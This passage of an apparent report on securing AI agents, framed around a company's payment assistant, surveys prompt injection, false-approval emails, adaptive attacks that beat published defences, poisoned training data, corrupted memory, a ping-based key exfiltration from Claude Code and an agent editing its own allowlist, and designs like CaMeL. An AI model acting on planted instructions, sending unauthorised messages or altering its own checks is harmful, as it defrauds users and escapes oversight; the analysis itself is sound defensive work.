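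A language model has no such gap, because everything reaches it as a single stream of text. Developers can label an email as data, or train the model to give less weight to instructions in emails. In David C's view, these methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't make one. Ordinary software that acts as a confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

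This argument applies to current designs, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. Cohen observed in 1987 that nothing fundamental separates information used as data from information used as a program, yet engineers have built databases and processors that enforce a separation. They might do the same for language models, but nobody has shown how to do it while keeping the models as useful.

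SQL injection also shows that delaying protection can be harmful. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

### A false approval looks like a true one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a perfect separation of data from instructions would leave AI assistants vulnerable to false information. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is information rather than an instruction, and the assistant needs it to do its job. The assistant should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false. A defence that ignores all such claims would also ignore the true ones.

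Let p be the probability that the assistant pays, given everything it can see. The chance of a wrongful payment is p if the claim is false, and the chance of a wrongful refusal is 1 − p if it is true. These add up to 1 whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A more capable model does no better, because it has the same evidence in both cases.

The theorem holds only if the two cases look identical to the assistant. A telephone call to the head of department or a digital signature would tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved that every system faces such a pair. They argue informally that attackers can make an endless number of claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them. That seems plausible for an assistant that handles all sorts of requests. It is less convincing for a narrow task such as changing a supplier's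 bank account, where the company can insist on the same check every time.

To test whether existing defences detect false approvals, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply or made a neutral remark. Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored every email. Their AUROCs, the probability that a classifier scores a random email with a false claim higher than a random neutral one, were 0.43 and 0.59. Guessing gives 0.5.

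The classifiers did poorly on a task they weren't built for. They detect phrases typical of prompt injection, which these emails didn't contain, and their only input was the email. Whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user told the assistant, and no program can work that out from the email alone.

Agents that did see the user's request also did badly. When the user asked only for a summary, the open-weights model Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that contained a false claim. But it also replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails, so most of its errors came from ignoring the limits of the request. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2% of the emails that contained a false claim and 85.1% of the neutral ones.

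In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran an email assistant and a second copy of the model attacked it. Again, the user hadn't authorised the assistant to send anything. The original emails with false claims led it to send a message in only one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). The attacking model then wrote its own emails and revised them after each failure, with three independent series of up to 15 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The most successful emails made the false permission look as if it came from the user, and the assistant had no way to check.

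The attacker had advantages that a real thief might lack. It could read the assistant's standing instructions, and it got detailed feedback after every attempt. The instructions also told the assistant to send messages without asking the user whenever sending seemed appropriate, and any message sent counted as a success, however harmless. But the attacker often didn't need repeated attempts, since its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

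In a test without an attacker, AI assistants took fewer unapproved actions when the user had set clear limits. A colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to write to somebody outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of 100 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

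### What is proved, argued and measured

People often cite these results together as evidence that AI systems can't be secure, but they have different standing.

| Finding | Standing | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No program detects every virus without error (Cohen) | Proved | The detector must always answer, for any program |
| No exact guard exists for an undecidable policy (Amer and colleagues) | Proved | The model can produce every string |
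| An exact monitor exists for a list of forbidden actions (Amer and colleagues) | Proved | The monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| A fast filter can miss every disguised prompt (Ball and colleagues) | Proved, if time-lock puzzles exist | A model that decodes the disguise |
| No wrapper has all three properties (Bhatt and colleagues) | Proved | Similar prompts must get similar rewrites |
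| An agent that can't tell true approval from false must risk one error or the other (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Proved | The evidence is identical in both cases |
| Attackers can keep finding claims that nobody can check (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Argued | How many kinds of request the agent accepts |
| Prompt injection may never have a complete fix (David C) | Argued | Models keep their current design |
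| False approvals beat an email assistant in 96.7% of scenarios (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Measured | One set-up, with up to 45 attempts per scenario |

The company should sort a supplier's promises in the same way. Amer and colleagues recommend expressing a rule about meaning as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and adversary. The company's contract could therefore require that the assistant never pay an unlisted account, and that it send a misleading email in no more than, say, one in 200 attacks. An engineer can verify the first requirement by examining the payment code and every route to the bank. Checking the second requires a test and an agreement about how hard the testers will try.

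## What does a security test prove about a system that learns and changes?

Suppose the supplier accepts the contract, and testers check whether at most one attack in 200 makes the assistant send a misleading email. They try 600 attacks, and all of them fail. This result supports a claim only about attacks like those 600 on the version they tested, which the supplier may replace within weeks, so the company can't conclude from it that the assistant is secure in general.

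### Herley's asymmetry

No observation can show that a system is secure, although a single successful attack shows that it isn't (Herley, 2016, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*). A system that has run for years without trouble may have no flaws, or it may have flaws that nobody has found yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove the password safe. Adding a deadline makes a security claim testable, but only after the deadline has passed, which is too late to be useful. The company, for example, would have to wait until 2027 is over to check whether any thief had tricked the assistant by then.

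The asymmetry also means that nobody can refute advice such as "You need this filter to be secure." To do so, somebody would have to find a secure system that lacks the filter, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. No evidence can therefore justify dropping a protection, even though new attacks can always justify adding one. Herley's example is the rule that people should use a different strong password for every account. Somebody with 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of π.

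Saying only that the filter "improves" security doesn't solve the problem, because if companies with and without it suffer equally, the seller can call it a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, a seller could claim that testers with 200 attempts each will succeed half as often when the filter is on. That claim could turn out to be false, so testing it is informative.

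Proofs also depend on assumptions about attackers. If an engineer wrongly assumes that a thief can't reach the bank by another route, a theft will eventually expose the mistake. But nothing will expose the mistake of assuming that thieves can do something they can't, so the company will keep paying for protection it doesn't need.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Tests can still put an upper bound on how often a specified kind of attack succeeds. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If all n attacks fail, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n.

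By this rule, 300 attacks with no successes support a claim that the success rate is under 1%, and the company's 600 support a claim of under one in 200. A claim of under one in 1,000 would take 3,000. If one attack succeeds, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers would need about 950 attacks to support the contract's figure of one in 200.

An assistant can also pass by luck, even at the 95% confidence level. If a supplier runs 300 trials on each of twenty assistants whose true failure rate is 1%, it should expect about one of them to show no failures. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the supplier ran but didn't report.

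The trials must also be independent. Anthropic's browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the limit is about 0.3%. But if some scenarios are easy to attack and others impossible, the ten attempts at one scenario mostly repeat the same observation. With only 110 independent observations, the limit is 2.7%.

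Even a large independent sample of attacks may not represent the attacks the system will face, because an attacker has good reason to look for one that isn't on the testers' list.

### Attackers who study the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how much this matters. They designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules.

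The attacks all repeat a loop in which the attacker writes some texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in several ways, including with one language model that rewrote promising attacks and another that they trained on the scores. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

Most defences failed more than 90% of the time:

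| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Uses a separate classifier to look for attacks | Over 90% |
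| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to look for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those low rates were misleading because the fixed attacks weren't adapted to the defences. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete first. MELON runs the model a second time and asks it only to summarise the results of the first run. If the model takes the same actions anyway, MELON attributes them to something in those results. To evade this check, the attackers added a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was summarising a file.

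Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the case of the filters, the filter's own confidence score after each attempt. A thief writing to the accounts department gets much less feedback. The researchers also picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and warn that the rates aren't comparable between defences. So the results don't predict how often thieves will succeed, but they do show that the near-zero figures were little guide to how the defences would cope with a determined attacker. The researchers say that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

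Automated attackers can also miss attacks that work. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively beat all of them.

### Public competitions

Companies have since paid the public to attack newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Each contestant could plant text in one place, such as an email, a file or a web page. The text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, contestants had to get an agent that was checking for urgent messages to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

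The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* similarly reports both a 100% attack success rate for 50 agents and one violation in every 25 chats in an earlier Gray Swan competition. Both kinds of figure are correct, but a buyer who sees only one gets a misleading picture.

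Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants gave no sign of running out of attacks. Against several models, the rise became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody had found a method that others could reuse. A test that stopped after 3,000 attempts would not have shown this. One participant contributed all of a family of nearly identical attacks, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so the result of a competition can depend on who enters.

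Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weights model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A supplier can therefore get a flattering result by testing a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one.

The reruns also showed that known attacks don't always work again, even on the same model. If an attack works half the time and a repair doesn't change that, a single retest has a 50% chance of missing it. Five retests reduce that chance to about 3%.

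Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Those advantages are a good reason to expect fewer successes in practice, but they don't make the rates an upper bound. The rates average over all contestants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker may do much better.

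Gray Swan has since held the competition repeatedly, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also a sponsor of a three-week bug bounty that pays people for finding flaws in the versions of agents that customers use. This should give a better idea of what attackers can do to finished products, which have more safeguards than a bare model.

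### Figures from the developers

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic's cards list success rates by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat noted that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 separated the settings in a way that other developers' cards didn't. The table shows results for two models from the first half of 2026, as VentureBeat reported them. A dash means VentureBeat gave no figure.

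| Model | Setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The first three rows describe one model. VentureBeat reported that attackers failed when it wrote code but usually succeeded eventually when it operated a graphical interface. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that clicks through a supplier's web portal.

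In later tests, the success rate of Gray Swan's fixed attacks after fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. But in coding, the success rate per attempt rose from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 56.87% for Fable 5.1, because by then Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on the test scenarios. The tests probably differed in other ways too, but most likely both the models and the attackers improved, and a falling rate on a fixed set of attacks shows only the improvement in the models.

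Opus 5 also got a perfect score. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, this is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. The result also doesn't cover attacks by other routes. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that, in the same month, the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. Claude's extension ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real. Six lines of code could fake a click, even if the model resisted every planted instruction.

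Less detail is available for the other large developers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks arrived directly in the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The company assistant is exposed to the second kind of attack. The competition's rerun attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

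### What changes after the test

All these figures describe one version of a system on one day. Traditional security policies could rely on a program doing a fixed set of jobs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an Android developer can list the permissions an app needs before anyone installs it, whereas an agent's task comes from the user's words and can develop as the work goes on. The agent's components also change, often without any decision by the company using the agent.

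| Change | Assurance that lapses | What would renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model or its built-in instructions | All measured attack success rates | The old tests, plus new attacks designed for the new version |
| Somebody fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples | The provider's published results and the company's own | A check of the examples, then tests of the fine-tuned model |
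| The agent adds notes to its memory | Results from tests that began with an empty memory | A record of where each note came from, and tests on a copy of the current memory |
| New documents enter the search store | Results from tests on the old collection | Checks on documents as they arrive, and tests with hostile documents planted among them |
| A toolmaker alters a tool's description | The company's review of the tool | A new review before the agent sees the new description |

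Providers update their models frequently. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A provider can also change how a product behaves without retraining the model, by rewriting its built-in instructions. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared these instructions for Fable 5.0 and 5.1 and found that some rules had been rewritten, including those on when to use bullet points. Built-in instructions can also affect safety. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, on its own website, the safety instructions there improved how the model handled harmful requests.

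A newer model isn't necessarily better at everything. When Mythos 5 came out, it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but Anthropic placed it between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but in Anthropic's test on a set of cybersecurity requests, it also refused legitimate ones more often.

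Even fine-tuning meant to improve security can have side effects. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection sent more unauthorised replies than the original. The company should therefore test a fine-tuned model on all its duties, including those the training wasn't meant to change.

The search store changes most often. If forty messages arrive every working day, after ten weeks the store holds 2,000 that the testers never saw. Retesting after each message would be impractical, but the company can ask testers to plant hostile documents in the store and measure how the assistant handles them. That result stays useful for longer than a finding that the store was clean on the day of the test.

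Tool descriptions are easier to control. The company can store a digital fingerprint of the description it approved and have ordinary code block the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches. This catches changes to the description but not to the program behind it. Changing the program was enough for the malicious MCP update of 2025, which secretly copied customers' emails to an attacker.

### Poisoned training data

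An attacker may also influence a model before anyone tests it, by publishing text that ends up in its training data. That text could create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on how much poisoned text it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when they read the trigger. The largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so if attackers had needed to poison a fixed share of the text, it would have taken proportionally more documents.

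Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to pay a thief. The leading models are also much larger than the ones tested, and go through further training that might weaken a backdoor. But the number matters because almost anyone could publish 250 web pages. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. If a company fine-tunes its assistant on several years of correspondence, a regular supplier may have written a few hundred of the emails.

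Testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the inputs the system will receive later, and no ordinary trial contains the trigger. A trigger of ten random lowercase letters could be any of about 141 trillion strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four and a half years. The company can't read the provider's training data either, so its best protection is to limit what the assistant can do, in case it has a backdoor.

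### Corrupted memory

An attacker can target a system's memory without access to its training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which could store facts about the user for later conversations. A malicious document or website could plant an instruction in that memory. From then on, the app would send everything the user discussed with it to a server the attacker controlled.

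The user only had to encounter the malicious text once. Deleting the document or closing the conversation didn't help, because the instruction was now saved with the user's own preferences, which the app could reasonably treat as trustworthy. A tester who opened a new account would have used the same model and found nothing wrong, because the instruction was stored only in the affected user's memories.

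*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames the attack on the system's design. Text from outsiders could alter a trusted store, the app could contact any server, and nothing stopped private information from flowing out. Fixing any one of these flaws would have blocked the attack or limited the damage, whether or not the planted text fooled the model.

The company's assistant keeps notes on suppliers. Suppose an email in March leads it to note that a supplier "prefers payment to the new account". In May the testers send 600 malicious emails, all of which fail, and in June the assistant acts on the note. To catch this, the testers would have to work on a copy of the live memory. Even then they might overlook the note, because it looks like hundreds of legitimate ones. A record that the note came from an outside email would let the company find it, or let ordinary code exclude it from payment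 decisions.

### Testing all the time

A company can run a set of attacks every night instead of once a year, mainly so that a bad update shows up the next morning. But small nightly tests are hard to interpret. Suppose an update raises the attacks' success rate from 0.5% to 2%. With 100 attacks a night, the chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 87%, so a single success is weak evidence that anything has changed. With 600 attacks, the company would expect three successes before the update and twelve after it, which is much easier to notice.

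Attacks can be cheap. The competition's prize fund was $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per successful attack. This excludes the cost of running the models, designing scenarios and judging results. It may also be a poor guide to a serious attacker's behavior, since prizes averaged less than $90 per participant and a thief who expects to steal €100,000 can justify much more effort. The company's larger cost is probably maintaining a realistic copy of the assistant, with its own inbox, memory and pretend bank, so that tests don't send real money or confuse real suppliers. The copy must change whenever the original does, or the test results will gradually stop applying to the system in use.

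The number of old attacks to test also keeps growing, because nobody can prove that one is safe to delete. An attack that has failed for two years might work on the next model. Herley describes the same problem with protections. The company can at least rank attacks by how often they have exposed a fault and run the least useful ones less often.

Nightly tests measure resistance to attacks that the testers know about or can generate. Automated attackers widen that range by generating variations, but in Nasr and colleagues' comparison people still beat defences that the automated search could not. Test results also become less informative once a supplier trains its model on the failed cases, because a perfect score on those cases may then show only that the model has learned them. Keeping some attacks secret from the supplier delays this, and regular competitions supply new ones.

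### One model update

The assistant's vendor announces that the orchestrator will move to a newer model in two weeks, while the cheap invoice reader will stay the same. The company already has two security results. An engineer confirmed that the assistant can't pay an account missing from the approved list, and 600 attacks failed to make it send a misleading email.

The second result now describes a model that is about to be replaced. The provider's documentation gives the company reason to expect the new model to behave differently. For example, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers changes in how that model handles approvals, sub-agents and instructions written for earlier models, all of which the assistant depends on. The company's standing instruction to "ask the clerk before anything unusual" may have a different effect, even though its wording is the same.

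The testers run the 600 attacks on a copy of the assistant with the new model and the current memory. Four succeed, a rate of 0.67%, and with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. This is weak evidence that the new model is worse, because if the two versions were equally vulnerable, four successes across both tests would all fall on the new one about one time in sixteen. But the contract requires evidence of a rate below 0.5%, and the company no longer has it. A determined thief may also succeed more often than the testers did, since they wrote these attacks with the old model in mind.

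All four emails claimed that the clerk had already approved the message. The vendor changes the assistant so that approval counts only if the clerk presses a button outside the email system. Rerunning the four attacks several times each would show that the repair stops those four, but not that it stops others. The testers therefore write 600 new attacks, including many designed to imitate or get around the button. If none succeeds, the company can again say "under one in 200", this time about the new version.

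The company could keep the old model for now, if the provider still offers it. That preserves the old test result but gives up any improvement in the new model, which can be large, as the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests. Attackers also keep learning about a model while it stays in service. Waiting two weeks for testing seems reasonable, but waiting a year would probably leave the company with a weaker model than its competitors have.

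The approved list takes much less work to recheck after an update. An engineer spends an afternoon checking that the update didn't change the payment code, the list or the routes to the bank, and doesn't need to run any attacks.

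## What can be guaranteed by limiting what an AI system may do?

The engineer can recheck the approved list in an afternoon because it works the same way whatever the model does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes securing the whole agent this way, by treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing security in the software around it.

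On this view, security holds as long as the surrounding software blocks any forbidden action the model attempts, whatever the cause. The model may have been fooled by a planted email, made a mistake, or picked up bad aims in training. A model that resists attacks still helps, because the software then has fewer forbidden actions to block, but the company shouldn't have to rely on that resistance.

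### Five principles and eleven attacks

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for security to hold. For the assistant, that includes the operating system, the monitor that checks each action, the rules it applies and the approved list. The model, most tools and whatever those tools return are outside the trusted computing base.

The paper uses five established security principles to analyse eleven attacks on real AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agents Cursor and Devin. The last column below counts the attacks that broke each principle, according to the paper's summary, and one attack can break several.

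| Principle | What it would mean for the assistant | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: each part has only the permissions its task needs | The invoice reader can't open the payroll folder | 6 |
| Complete mediation: the monitor checks every request, with no way round | Every route to the bank goes through the same check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance: nothing untrusted can alter the trusted computing base | No email can add an account to the approved list | 2 |
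| Secure information flow: rules govern where data may go, even after an authorised part has read it | Payroll figures can't leave in a message | 11 |
| Allowance for human error | The design still works if a clerk sometimes approves without reading | 2 |

One of the eleven attacks shows why permissions alone are not enough. Instructions hidden in a code file led Anthropic's Claude Code to read secret keys and then run "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked the user before running many commands that could send data out, but Anthropic had listed ping as harmless. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and the attacker had the agent put the keys in that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. An agent may have good reasons to read keys and to run ping, but nothing stopped Claude Code from passing the keys to ping.

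In another attack, planted text made the coding agent Amp edit its own settings file. The agent could add malicious commands to the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking, so the list gave no protection.

The analysis is limited because the researchers chose the attacks, classified them afterwards, and didn't rebuild the products to check that the principles would have stopped the attacks. Information flow probably appears in all eleven partly because the category is broad enough to include both leaked secrets and instructions from strangers that reach the system. For several of the attacks, the paper concedes that a complete defence is still an open research problem.

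### Removing one leg of the trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents it.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown this kind of theft since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest leg to remove. This is true of the company's assistant, which needs private records and strangers' mail to do its job but rarely needs to write to an address nobody at the company has seen before.

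However, it is easy to overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. An agent that can load images from the web can put stolen data in an image's address, as in the attack on ChatGPT's memory, or in the address of a link that the user clicks. Users can also create the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from different makers, and a single tool can provide all three parts. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

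The trifecta tests only for data theft. A thief who wants the assistant to pay a new bank account doesn't need any private data to leave the company.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the third leg to cover this case. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
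- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta shows how to redesign an email assistant by restricting any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or it could work somewhere with no sensitive data. A third option is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

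For the accounts department, the first version fails if a thief breaks into a trusted supplier's mailbox, and the second can't pay anyone. The third is the most practical. An agent may also switch versions during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that an agent with only the first and third properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies in the company's name could publish something defamatory without access to any private files. Counting properties is a quick way to spot a dangerous design, but Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

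### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep all three properties but controls how they interact. It develops an earlier idea of Willison's, in which one model plans and a second model reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Hansen:

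1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches Hansen's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number in the format the program asked for.
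4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from those values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule. The rule for payments might refuse any account number that came from an email.

If the email contains an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger, the file isn't sent, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't send anything. The email can still make the quarantined model return the thief's account number, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules, which apply information flow control to the agent.

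The disadvantage is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If Hansen put the amount in a spreadsheet attached to the email, and the program has no step for opening spreadsheets, the task fails, whereas an ordinary agent would open the spreadsheet.

### What the restrictions cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on sixteen banking-assistant tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. They also tested Randori, their successor to CaMeL. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed when not under attack and the total number of successful attacks across both models.

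| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 67% | 71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75% | 65% | 2 of 864 |

With the rules off, CaMeL's separation of planning from reading stopped nearly every attack. Turning the rules on stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The rules may be more useful than this suggests, because the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who knew which five worked without the rules would use only those. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain, so separation alone was generally enough. The labels matter for the other third. All the completion rates are very uncertain because there were only sixteen tasks.

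Randori always enforces its rules and avoids most of the loss in two ways. It first tests its program on an artificial copy of the bank account, where it can correct mistakes without being exposed to hostile text, and then runs the program for real. It also allows endorsement, in which the program declares in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

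Both successful attacks on Randori exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it requested, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside its threat model. Labels record where a request came from but not whether it is honest, and the user wanted the agent to act on the file.

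CaMeL applies its rules as each tool call comes up, so a long task can fail at the last step. CaMeLoT instead checks the whole program before it runs. It maps the program's possible steps and looks for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT could therefore enforce a rule that every payment to a supplier must be followed by a confirmation, which a monitor can't enforce exactly while the program runs. Its map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so it may also reject some safe programs.

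### Protected agents that pass text to each other

A group of agents can be vulnerable even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a group from an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. They asked the group to send a summary of the job applicants to a colleague, Julie, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

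The first two agents kept to their programs. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if at least one tool returns untrusted data, almost any group of such agents allows that data to influence another agent's plan.

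The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. CaMeL could therefore add little protection to the strongest models on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model may still work.

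On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. All these tests ran without rules on data, so they measure only the reduction from planning ahead and keeping the channels apart. Adding the rules would likely lower the rate further, as it did in the banking tests.

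### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Few people use designs like CaMeL. In May 2026, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues tested how well four popular open-source agents enforce simpler limits (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). All four run on the user's own computer and can take on new abilities. The sixteen attacks tested protections that operating systems have long provided, such as keeping one user's data from another. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

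| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
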